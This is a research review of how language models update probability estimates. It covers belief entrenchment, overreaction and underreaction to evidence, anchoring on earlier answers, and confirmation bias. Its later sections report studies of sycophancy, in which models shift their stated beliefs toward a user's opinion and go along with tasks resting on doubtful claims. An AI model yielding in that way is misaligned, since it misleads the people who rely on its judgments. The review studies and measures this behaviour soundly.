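The Martingale Score is the fitted value of β₁. If it is positive, high estimates tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, an estimate that starts at 80% rises on average 3 points more than one that starts at 50%.

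They applied this to written reasoning, treating the model's belief at the start of a step as the prior and its belief at the end as the posterior. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, worked through forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. The models either reasoned alone or debated a copy of themselves. Each did so with no special instructions, with a prompt to think critically, and with a prompt to argue only for its existing view.

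When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average scores were 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Each score is a slope for a single reasoning step, so the effect could build up over a long answer. Debate helped in forecasting, where none of the 18 debate scores differed significantly from zero.

The prompts clearly affected forecasts made alone, where the average score was 0.062 for models told to argue for their existing view, 0.031 with no special prompt and 0.018 with the critical-thinking prompt. On paper decisions, however, the only three negative scores came from models told to argue for their existing view, although that prompt should have made them the most entrenched.

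In forecasting, setups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. A score near zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a score of 0.04 to one slightly worse than 0.25. The setups differ in many ways, so this correlation doesn't establish that entrenchment caused the errors. He et al. concede that they didn't demonstrate the link for paper decisions.

### Whose estimates are these?

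In this study, GPT-4o estimated the probabilities, not the tested models. It read their reasoning and, as instructed, gave its own assessment after each step as "an independent third-party observer". The scores therefore reflect how the reasoning changed GPT-4o's estimates. If a text argues for one side throughout, a reader who leaned that way after the first paragraph will probably lean further by the last.

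He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's estimates with those of three other models and two people and found correlations from 0.72 to 0.88. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4o, but the tested models might still have given different numbers if asked.

A positive score can also come from Bayesian updates, because the martingale condition concerns the forecaster's own expectations. On real questions, it holds only if the starting estimates are calibrated. Suppose a forecaster says 60% for events that happen 80% of the time and 40% for events that happen 20% of the time. It then gets a clue that points the right way four times in five, and applies Bayes' rule exactly. Its 60% estimates will rise by 7 points on average and its 40% estimates will fall by 7, because both were too cautious at the start. This gives a Martingale Score of 0.7.

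The link with worse Brier scores suggests that excessive caution doesn't fully explain the positive scores. But He and colleagues also found a small overall tendency for estimates to move towards the right answer during reasoning, so the updates were not simply harmful.

### What measurement noise does to the slope

Noise could not easily have produced the positive scores, because it pushes the slope in the other direction. The measured prior appears twice in the regression, once on its own and once with a minus sign inside the update. If the measured prior is too high by chance, the update will look too low. For a forecaster whose estimates never really change, the expected slope is

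−σ² / (σ² + s²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the prior and s is the standard deviation of the true priors across questions. If s is 25 points, noise of 5 points gives a slope of −0.04. Noise of 8.5 points, roughly what Jhang's repeated answers implied for Qwen3-8B, gives −0.10.

If the errors in He's study were independent, the true slopes were probably somewhat higher than the reported ones. The bias may be small, though, because GPT-4o gave all the probabilities for a chain of reasoning in one reply. The prior and posterior may therefore share some of the same error, which would cancel out of the update.

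Noise is a bigger concern when the slope is negative. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the Martingale Score to reasoning models that chose experiments and received data, and found that they overreacted to new data. It also measured excess movement, which compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. In the usual version, movement is the squared change in probability and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a Bayesian, movement should equal the fall in uncertainty on average. For instance, going from 50% to certainty is a movement of 0.25 and reduces uncertainty by 0.25.

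Noise can also make this statistic look like overreaction. Independent errors of 5 percentage points in each estimate add 0.005 to the average squared change, while correctly updating from 50% on a likelihood ratio of 1.2 gives a squared change of only 0.002. But noise of constant size would affect every step equally. In the biochemical tasks, beliefs moved most at the first step and later updates were closer to the Bayesian standard, which suggests at least some real overreaction at the start.

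A simple fix is to measure each prior twice, using one measurement to predict the update and the other to calculate it. The errors are then independent, so noise alone no longer produces a slope.

### Drift when a model reads its own answers

A model's own answers are not new evidence about the world, so reading them shouldn't change its estimates on average. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Drift to Coherence* by telling a model to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one reply, so that each new answer depended on the earlier ones. They read the probability of every option from the token probabilities.

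The estimates can change after any particular answer without breaking the martingale condition. Suppose option C starts at 60%. If writing C raises its probability to 70% and writing something else lowers it to 45%, the average is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%, which satisfies the condition. If writing C raises it to 80% and writing something else leaves it at 60%, the average is 72%, which breaks the condition because the probability of C has risen on average without any new evidence.

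With Llama 3.1 8B and commonsense questions, the average probabilities drifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that a longer list of past answers summarizes the model's uncertainty, which the model then reproduces. They also tried supplying such a list from the start, by asking the plain question several times in separate runs and putting those answers into the prompt. Five of these "seed" answers removed most of the drift.

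This verdict is milder than that of earlier work on artificial tasks, such as generating random numbers, which concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) also tries to soften that conclusion, accepting that models violate the martingale condition but arguing that they still use information almost optimally on average. Filbry and colleagues describe this as an average over the possible orders of the evidence, which gives little assurance to a user who shows a model the evidence in only one order.

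Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for a martingale but not sufficient. For example, a model's estimates could rise predictably after some sequences of answers and fall predictably after others, leaving the average unchanged.

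## With real-world evidence, do models overreact or underreact?

Igoe and colleagues conclude that language models overreact to the results of biological experiments, but *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) concludes that they underreact to news. The evidence for overreaction is much stronger, mainly because Igoe's team used a measure that can distinguish overreaction from underreaction.

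### Judging updates by outcomes

Even when the likelihood ratio is unknown, an analyst with enough resolved cases can estimate how large a model's updates should have been. Suppose a model gives 200 hypotheses a probability of 50%. It then reads one more result about each, leaves 100 at 50% and raises the other 100 to 80%. Going from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by 4, which is a change of 6 decibans. If the model weighed the results correctly, the odds of being true should be four times as high for the hypotheses it raised as for those it left at 50%.

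Now suppose that 40 of the unchanged hypotheses turn out to be true, and 57 of the raised ones. The odds of truth are 40/60 = 0.67 for the unchanged hypotheses and 57/43 = 1.33 for the raised ones. That is only twice as high, a difference of 3 decibans. In general, among cases with the same starting probability, a shift of w decibans should change the odds of truth by w decibans. Igoe and colleagues summarize how far a model departs from this with a slope:

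β = difference in the log-odds of truth / difference in the model's log-odds

Here β is 3/6 = 0.5. A β of 1 means that updates are the right size on average, a β below 1 means overreaction, and a β above 1 means underreaction. Multiplying an update's weight by β gives the justified weight. The model updated by 6 decibans but should have updated by 3, which would have taken it from 50% to 67% instead of 80%.

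β doesn't depend much on whether the starting probability was right. Only 40% of the unchanged hypotheses were true, so 50% was too high, but the same error affects the raised hypotheses and cancels out of the comparison. On real data, Igoe and colleagues sort updates into five sizes, compare them within five bands of starting probability, and fit a slope in which the largest updates count most.

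### Real experiments in biology

EDB-Bio takes its hypotheses from three collections of data:

| Collection | Example of a hypothesis | What makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| Tahoe: drug experiments on cancer cells | Encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in the cell line SNU-1 | A large enough, statistically significant change in that direction |
| DepMap: experiments that disable genes | The cell line MERO25 needs the gene DIS3L to grow | Disabling the gene slows growth past a set threshold |
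| GWAS Catalog: genetic studies of people | One variant of a piece of DNA lowers a certain ratio of blood fats | A statistically significant association in that direction |

A single measurement, hidden from the model, determines whether each hypothesis is true. The model reads other results, including some closely related to the hypothesis and some irrelevant controls. For the encorafenib hypothesis, it read that the drug had lowered the gene's activity in a line of lung cancer cells and raised it in a line of skin cancer cells. The hypothesis turned out to be true. Most single results should move an estimate very little, since 88% of those in the drug data are inconclusive.

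To measure updates, the researchers took 256 hypotheses from each collection and asked for a probability 17 times, first with no results, then with one, and so on up to 16. On average, every model's estimate rose after supporting results and fell after opposing ones.

The models did worse on the size of their updates, and all seven had a β below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3-30B answering without reasoning. When this model raised its estimate from 50% to 80%, the evidence typically justified raising it only to 54.5%. The highest was 0.89, for Ibis0, a version of the same model that Igoe's team had trained on the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were in between. Only Ibis0's β was statistically compatible with 1.

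The two leading models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their Brier scores (0.277 for Claude and 0.288 for GPT) were worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

### How a model can be "underconfident" and still overreact

Igoe and colleagues call the untrained models "underconfident", meaning only that the stated probabilities were too low. This is consistent with overreaction, because a model that starts too low can overreact to evidence and still end up too low. Suppose a model initially gives a 10% probability to each of a set of hypotheses, half of which are true. For one of them, it reads a result with a likelihood ratio of 2 but treats the ratio as 4, so its estimate rises to 31%. The correct estimate is 67%.

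The low estimates may partly reflect accurate knowledge of how rare these effects are. Only about 9% of the measurements in the drug data show a significant change, and in DepMap, cells need the gene in about 10% of gene and cell-line pairs. A model that knew these frequencies, but not that half of the benchmark's hypotheses are true, would start with estimates that are too low.

The results for individual collections fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5's calibration error was only 0.08 on the GWAS Catalog, which mostly records positive findings, compared with 0.33 on the drug data and 0.31 on DepMap. But telling models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly, so natural frequencies are probably not the whole explanation.

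### How much of the overreaction is real?

Each probability in the update test was a single answer, and most models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this noise lowers β. Suppose a model answers 50% and then 80% purely by chance. Its underlying estimate is probably somewhere in between. If the model's underlying estimates are sound, hypotheses with such a jump will be true more often than those that stayed at 50%, but by only about half as many decibans as the jump implies. Noise alone could therefore produce a β of about 0.5, or less if the underlying estimates barely differ between hypotheses.

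This makes it hard to know how much the leading models overreact. But noise is unlikely to explain a β as low as 0.13, and it can't explain the β of 0.41 for one version of Ibis0, which outputs a number directly instead of writing it and has no randomness. That version still had the best Brier score of any model tested.

Rounding can also make updates look too large, since it can turn a tiny internal change into a jump from 90% to 95%. It often leaves the answer unchanged instead, but the researchers excluded updates of exactly zero when they calculated β. These made up 68% of all updates for the version of Ibis0 with a β of 0.89. Because β measures only nonzero updates, it could be close to 1 even for a model that often fails to update when it should.

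A model can also have a low β because it sometimes updates in the wrong direction, even if its updates are the right size. Suppose every result has a likelihood ratio of 4, either for or against the hypothesis, and a model always moves by the correct 6 decibans but in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. Its β would be about 0.45. Smaller updates would improve its forecasts, but getting the direction right would improve them more.

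Something like this may be happening with Claude Opus 5. After 16 results, its estimates had moved towards the truth by an average of only 1.4 decibans, the least of any model. The version of Ibis0 that outputs a number directly had moved by 3.7. Claude's β shows that its individual updates were larger than the outcomes justified, although its small total movement alone would suggest that it underreacts. Qwen3-30B without reasoning moved furthest towards the truth, by 4.4 decibans, and had the worst Brier score.

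### The order and combination of results

If a model treats evidence consistently, its estimate shouldn't depend on the order in which it reads a set of independent results. Igoe and colleagues tested this by placing one strong supporting result at each of four positions among nine neutral ones. They compared the model's estimate when the strong result came first with its average estimate when the result came later.

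They also tested whether models combine conflicting results correctly. They took a supporting result and made a mirror image of it, with the opposite effect but otherwise the same details. Weights of evidence should add up. If the supporting result alone moves a model by +5 decibans and its mirror image alone by −4, the two together should move it by +1. The combination error is the distance from this sum. These are the results for the untrained models:

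| Model | Brier score | AUROC | Effect of reading the strong result first (decibans) | Combination error (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | −0.27 | 1.55 |

The order effects are small. Even the largest in the table would move an estimate of 50% by only 4 points, and GPT-5.6-Sol's is indistinguishable from zero. The combination errors are more serious. An error of 7.54 decibans means the odds are wrong by a factor of almost six.

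GPT-5.6-Sol combined the results almost perfectly, but it could still be overreacting to each one. A model that doubled the weight of every result would still add the weights correctly, so it would pass the combination test with a β of 0.5. The test is also weakened by its use of mirror images, which are the same experiment with the opposite outcome. A careful reader who saw both might suspect an error in the data and discount them instead of adding their weights.

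Models also disagreed with the biologists who ranked the results by relevance. In the drug data, every model gave other drugs that shared the hypothesis drug's mechanism less weight than the ranking implied. The models may have been right. For example, the benchmark treats artesunate, a malaria drug, as sharing a mechanism with belumosudil, a drug for transplant complications. This seems to be because the data list both as inhibitors, which is a broad category.

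### News and the human crowd

Yuan and colleagues tested how models update their forecasts in response to news, using a benchmark called EvolveCast. They took yes/no questions from Metaculus and treated new comments on them as a sign that something relevant might have happened. For each comment, they searched for news from the previous week and kept the article most similar to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs.

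Six small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, rated each event's likelihood from 1 to 10, once as of the question's date and again as of the article's date, with the article's headline in the prompt. The researchers compared the change in a model's rating with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. They used the crowd's forecast instead of the final outcome because an outcome doesn't show what a reasonable forecaster should have believed at the time. That is true of a single question, but β avoids the problem by comparing updates with outcomes across many cases.

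They conclude that models often get the direction right but that their shifts are "heavily underresponsive". Their published measures don't support either claim well. The models' ratings matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) in 22% to 35% of cases, while random guessing would match it in 33%. The best model matched it in 49% of cases when it only had to name the direction.

To measure size, they averaged the squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's:

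(model's change − crowd's change)²

Squaring the difference between a model's update and the crowd's doesn't show whether the model moved too little or too much. If the crowd's forecast rises by 10 points, a model that doesn't move and a model that rises by 20 points both score 0.01. The six models scored between 0.023 and 0.027, which implies that their updates typically differed from the crowd's by about 15 or 16 points, in an unknown direction. The study's other measures of size and calibration have the same limitation because they also use squared differences. The study also doesn't report the score of a model that never updates, so readers can't tell whether the models' updates were closer to the crowd's than no update would have been.

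Even a signed measure would have been hard to interpret, because the crowd had seen everything that happened between the two dates, while a model saw one headline. If the crowd moved by 20 points over several months because of ten developments, a model that read about one of them may have been right to move by 5. Yuan and colleagues also gave three of the models all the articles collected for a question, but the average squared difference rose slightly for each model.

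The scales also make the comparison less reliable. One step on a scale from 1 to 10 is about ten percentage points, so a model can't express a change of 4 percentage points. The researchers also convert the crowd's forecasts with a formula that leaves 50% unchanged but turns 90% into 70% and 10% into 9%. If they used the converted figures in the comparison, as their notation implies, a crowd that went from 50% to 90% would count as moving only 20 points, and a model that made the same move would appear to overreact.

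EvolveCast's best sign of underreaction comes from a test that asked models only which direction the forecast should move. The two larger reasoning models tended to answer that it should stay the same. But when they received all the articles, they more often predicted a rise where the crowd hadn't moved, and the researchers say that smaller models "overreact noisily". The study shows that small models' updates match the crowd's poorly, but not that those updates are too small.

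Other work with news suggests that small models may overreact, at least in one direction. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found that small models' average forecast rose from 20% with no retrieved articles to 46% with three to five, although only 15% of the events in the test happened. Likely events probably get more news coverage, which could explain part of the rise. But adding five deliberately balanced articles also raised the average forecast, by 3 to 7 points depending on the system.

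On Prophet Arena, the market has an advantage over the models close to an outcome. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to traders' access to real-time information, and they exclude forecasts from the last three hours for that reason. The advantage therefore may not mean that the models underreact to news.

### Why the verdicts differ

Language models may also overreact in everyday reasoning. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) compared language models with people and with a program that used an explicit probability model, on problems about races. When a fast runner lost once to a slower one, the language models often concluded that the two were equally fast or that the slower one was faster, even if the other races suggested otherwise. People gave the upset less weight. This analysis rests partly on reading individual answers, and the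 paper calls it tentative.

The table compares this finding with those of the other studies that judged the size of updates. Several used artificial problems, but they help identify possible reasons for the disagreement.

| Study | Models | Type of estimate | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igoe and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Qwen3-30B | Stated probability after each result | Outcomes | Overreaction |
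| *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* | Reasoning models | Estimates after each experiment | Rules that Bayesian updates obey on average | Overreaction, mostly at the first step |
| *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* | Language models compared with people | Judgments about runners | People and an explicit probability model | Tentative sign of overreaction to surprises |
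| Ilanyan and Jain | Llama 3.1 70B | Probabilities of hidden poker hands | Calculated posterior | Overreaction |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | Nine open models without reasoning | Forecasts of coin tosses | Exact posterior | Overreaction after a full record, either error after a summary |
| Imran and colleagues | Base models | Token probabilities | The model's own likelihoods | Underreaction, perhaps mostly from noise |
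| Sobotka and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Probe on activations | Rules of a game | Underreaction late in the game |
| Yuan and colleagues | Six small open models | Rating from 1 to 10 | Human crowd | Reported underreaction, but the measure has no direction |

On balance, the evidence suggests that current models overreact when they state a probability after reading a single, usually weak, piece of evidence. The clearest signs of underreaction come from the token probabilities and activations of older models. But the studies differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the table which difference matters.

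Reasoning, the factor researchers have tested most directly, cut Qwen3-30B's combination error by more than half on EDB-Bio and removed most of the errors with coin tosses. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol still had a β below 1 on EDB-Bio with high reasoning effort. Reasoning seems to help models more with combining evidence than with judging how strong a real result is.

One possible explanation is how the estimates were obtained, which has been partly tested. Yuan and colleagues derived estimates from both token probabilities and ratings, and the results were almost the same. For their best model, the average squared difference was 0.0237 with token probabilities and 0.0232 with ratings. But this measure has no direction, so it can't show whether one method produces larger updates than the other. Chat training is another possible explanation, since the base models seemed to underreact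 and most of the chat models overreacted. Testing this would require running a base model and its chat version on the same evidence and judging both by the same standard.

Another possibility is that models update by roughly the same amount however strong the evidence is, as Llama 3.1 70B seemed to do in poker. Such a model would have a low β on EDB-Bio simply because most of the results there are weak. Researchers could test this by calculating β separately for conclusive and inconclusive results. They wouldn't need to run the models again, because Igoe and colleagues have released every model's predictions.

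## What moves the numbers besides the evidence?

A prompt often contains more than evidence, such as the model's own earlier answer, the user's opinion or another model's objection, and any of these can change the model's estimate.

Probability estimates should sometimes shift in response to a source's opinion. Suppose a source answers yes/no questions correctly 70% of the time. If it says "yes", the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3, so a forecaster at 50% should move to 70%. But if the source knows nothing that the forecaster hasn't already taken into account, the source's opinion should change nothing. We can call a shift an error only if we know what information the opinion adds.

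### The model's own earlier estimate

After testing how Qwen3-8B responded to changes in a patient's breathing measurements, Zeng and Zhang left the patient's record alone and changed only the risk estimate that the prompt presented as the model's previous one. Across 4,574 cases, raising this number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 points on average. The increase was 24.5 points when the model predicted whether patients would need vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The model roughly averaged the supplied number with its own reading of the record, giving the supplied number about 30% of the weight.

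An ideal reasoner would have given the earlier estimate almost no weight. An earlier estimate is useful if it rests on data the reasoner can no longer see. Here the prompt summarized the patient's last 24 hours, and every case fell within the first 24 hours of intensive care, so the summary covered the data behind any earlier estimate. The instructions may have contributed to the effect, though, because they told the model to keep or revise its previous assessment.

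The supplied numbers were invented, but Zeng and Zhang also showed eight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, their real earlier estimates. Among the new estimates whose accuracy changed, 53% to 60% became less accurate, depending on the model, and the average error rose by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Larger models weren't consistently better.

This result probably looks worse than it is. The error is the absolute difference between estimate and outcome, which isn't a proper score. Seeing its earlier estimate raised Qwen3-8B's new one by 9.5 points on average. At most half of the cases, and probably fewer, ended in ventilation within 24 hours, so raising all the estimates would increase the absolute error more often than it reduced it, even if the original estimates had been too low. If 31% of the cases ended in ventilation, adding 9.5 points to every estimate would raise the average error by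 3.6 points, which is the increase that Zeng and Zhang found for this model. The model's Brier score, which is a proper score, hardly changed, from 0.281 to 0.284.

Two prompts meant to reduce anchoring had little effect on Qwen3-8B. One told the model to assess the current record before looking at the earlier estimate, and the other warned that the earlier estimate might be wrong or out of date. Each reduced the earlier estimate's influence by less than 1.5 points. Neither made the new estimates more accurate, and the warning made them slightly less accurate.

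Zeng and Zhang then tried a rule that chooses between two estimates, the first made with the model's earlier estimate in view and the second made without it. The rule checks which of seven measurements, such as blood oxygen, have got better or worse. It keeps the first estimate only if the changes that support its difference from the second outnumber those that contradict it by at least two. Otherwise it uses the second. The rule kept 5.6% of the first estimates. Of the kept estimates that differed in accuracy from the second ones, 46.9% were less accurate, compared with 60.4% without the rule. But the average error was no lower than if the model had never seen its earlier estimates, and hiding them is much simpler.

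### Arbitrary numbers

Anchoring is the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B typically ignored anchors on general-knowledge questions but gave estimates almost equal to them when asked about invented quantities. The second result may not be a bias, since the anchor was the only information available.

A model's confidence seems to affect its susceptibility to anchors more than its accuracy does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which confident models could resist anchors even when they were wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that extra reasoning didn't reduce anchoring in the seven models tested. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt reduced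 anchoring slightly, but the test had only five items and the effect wasn't quite statistically significant.

### Seeing an earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied choices instead of numerical estimates. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt let it change its answer. The prompt showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also described another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, whose answer agreed, disagreed or was blanked out. The researchers recalibrated Gemma's token probabilities and used them to measure its confidence.

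The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden. Keeping an answer is reasonable when nothing has changed, but seeing the answer adds no evidence that it is correct. Yet with no advice, seeing it left the model's confidence 21 points too high on average. When the answer was hidden, average confidence was almost exactly right.

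Showing the model the first answer made no significant difference when the prompt attributed that answer to another model of similar size. Simple copying doesn't explain why the model tended to keep its own answers when it could see them. When the researchers gave it the easy task of picking the even number out of two and presented a wrong answer as its own, the model changed that answer 74.5% of the time. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed answers less often when it could see them (18.1%) than when they were hidden (42.6%).

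### Advice that disagrees

Losing confidence when a fairly accurate source disagrees is correct. If a model is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other answer, Bayes' rule lowers the confidence to 56%. If the adviser agrees, the confidence should rise to 87.5%. These are the actual changes as a multiple of the ideal ones, averaged over advisers of different accuracy, with the first answer hidden:

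| Model | Opposing advice | Supporting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 |

In the example, a model that overreacted as much as Gemma 3 12B did on average would lower its estimate to 27% after opposing advice but raise it only to 89% after supporting advice.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models overweight opposing advice and give supporting advice nearly the right weight. The first claim is better supported than the second. A model that is 75% confident should rise to 96% when an adviser with 90% accuracy agrees. Even if it rose to 100%, the ratio of its actual change in confidence to the ideal change would be only 1.17, so the experiment had little room to detect overreaction to support. The models were also told that the adviser had learned from the same data. If a model and its adviser tend to make the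 same mistakes, agreement is weaker evidence than the ideal calculation assumes.

The confidence levels at which Gemma 3 12B switched answers are clearer evidence that it overreacts to disagreement. An ideal reasoner should switch when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 77% with an adviser of 50% accuracy, 92% with one of 60%, and 96% with one of 70%. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss and should have had no effect.

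### "I believe" and "Emma believes"

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model yields to its user's view. *BASIL* tries to separate this from rational updating with three versions of each prompt. The first contains only the evidence, the second adds that a named person believes a certain outcome will occur, and the third replaces the name with "I". A stranger's opinion might be evidence, so some change in the model's estimate between the first two versions could be rational. Any further change between the second and third counts as sycophancy. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behavior was acceptable in a given culture.

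*BASIL* measures these movements in log-odds. The table converts them to percentage points for an estimate that starts at 50%:

| Model | Third person's opinion | Extra effect if it is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.0 | +26.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −2.0 | +15.1 |
| Mistral 7B | +6.6 | +8.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | +4.6 | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +8.0 | +1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.1 | +1.7 |

Without the control, which attributes the same opinion to a stranger, the test would have rated GPT-4o-mini as more sycophantic than Phi-4, because its estimates moved more in total. But most of GPT-4o-mini's movement also occurred when the opinion was a stranger's. The control assumes that the user knows no more than the stranger, which would often be false in a real conversation about the user's own life.

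A second measure of error compares the final estimate with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods. Adding the user's opinion changed this error by between −0.03 and +0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. Yielding to the user increased the error when the estimate was already too high by this standard, because it raised the estimate further, but reduced the error when the estimate was too low. In the latter case, sycophancy can hide a failure to respond to evidence.

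*BASIL* also describes a training method that rewards consistency with Bayes' rule. Training Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent estimates cut the extra effect of the user's opinion from 26 points to 3. However, the effect of a third person's opinion rose from −1 to +16, so the trained model yielded to both.

### Less sycophantic, or just more stubborn?

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (*Pander Score*, 2026) tested newer models without asking them for a probability. They wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, varying the user's attitude from skeptical to convinced, and removed prompts that contained new evidence. Other models then estimated the probability that each prompt and each reply implied. The score is the slope of the reply's log-odds on the user's, times 100. With a score of 28, raising the user's probability from 50% to 90% moves the reply's from 50% to about 65%.

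| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

The right-hand column covers prompts that assign a task based on a doubtful claim, such as a doctor asking for a report that supports discharging a patient whose symptoms "clearly indicate no serious risk". Botas and colleagues included only tasks where the truth of the claim seemed to matter. All 18 models they tested yielded more in these tasks than in conversation.

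The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. Two models wrote the prompts, and in conversation every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's. Claude Fable 5's score of +1 therefore doesn't show that it ignores users' opinions in general.

A low score can also be a bad sign, because a model that never changed its mind would score zero. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions. Half were questions the model had got right, paired with a wrong suggestion, and half were ones it had got wrong, paired with the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, so Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or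 a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Even if every suggestion Opus 5 adopted from these sources was right, it rejected nearly half of the right ones. Sonnet 5 adopted users' suggestions far too often, but it distinguished more between users and trustworthy sources.

The four models in this comparison took some account of reliability. They followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record, and when the user and a credible source suggested different wrong answers, they mostly chose the source's. But prompts with warnings against deferring to users also made the models less likely to follow credible sources.

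Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is mostly ordinary updating in which models give too much weight to what the user says, and less an attempt to win approval. In one test, they told models that only a private grader would see the answer, and the user's false belief had about the same effect as before. This gives their argument some support, but a habit that a model learned by pleasing people could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

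Their stronger evidence comes from experiments on the weights of two small open models. They identified 1,000 weights (out of billions) that supported sycophantic answers and set those weights to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same.

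### Keeping a conclusion

Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence that supports one's view and resist evidence against it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests models for this bias with logic puzzles about invented things. A puzzle might state that daxes normally glow and that a particular object is a dax, then add that this dax is an exception. After each new fact, the model answers yes, no or unknown to whether a conclusion holds.

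They took the cases where a model's last answer was "yes" and compared its accuracy after supporting facts with its accuracy after facts that overturned the conclusion. A gap of 0 means the two accuracies were equal, and a gap of 1 means the model was always right after supporting facts and always wrong after ones that overturned the conclusion. "Default rules" are puzzles like the one about daxes, and "inheritance" puzzles involve properties that pass down a hierarchy of categories.

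| Model | Default rules | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini, reasoning | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Reasoning almost eliminated the gap for Qwen3-32B, but GPT-5-mini, which also reasons, had a large gap on default rules. The order of the questions affected the gap too. After each fact in the default-rule puzzles, the researchers also asked whether the fact had strengthened or weakened the conclusion. Asking this first raised the gap from 0.67 to 0.82 for Qwen3-32B without reasoning, and from about zero to 0.26 for one version of Gemma 4.

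The gap may reflect a tendency to repeat earlier answers more than a preference for evidence that supports those answers. After a supporting fact, the right answer is another "yes", so a model that always repeated itself would have a gap of 1. Asking for probabilities could distinguish the two explanations, because a model that preferred supporting evidence would also raise its estimate too far after seeing it.

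They might also explain why GPT-5-mini recognized that an opposing fact weakened the conclusion 95% of the time, yet gave the correct new answer only 20% of the time. Under the puzzle's rules, the opposing fact determines the answer. But a model whose estimate fell from 95% to 60% could label the conclusion weaker and still answer "yes" without contradicting itself.

### Clinging and yielding at once

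A model can give too much weight both to its earlier answer and to advice that contradicts it, and these errors push its confidence in opposite directions. When Kumaran's team showed models their first answer along with opposing advice, Gemma 3 27B's two errors cancelled out, and its final confidence was within one point of the ideal on average. Gemma 3 12B ended up 9 points too confident, and GPT-4o ended up 25 points too low. Good calibration in this setting is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles either influence alone.

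The conflict with *DERELAB* is harder to resolve. Gemma 3 and GPT-4o gave too much weight to contrary advice, while most of the models that Sadhu and colleagues tested gave too little weight to contrary facts. The studies tested mostly different models, but they also presented the contrary information differently. An adviser states a rival answer outright, whereas a model given an exception in a puzzle has to work out that the correct answer has changed, with its earlier answers still in view.

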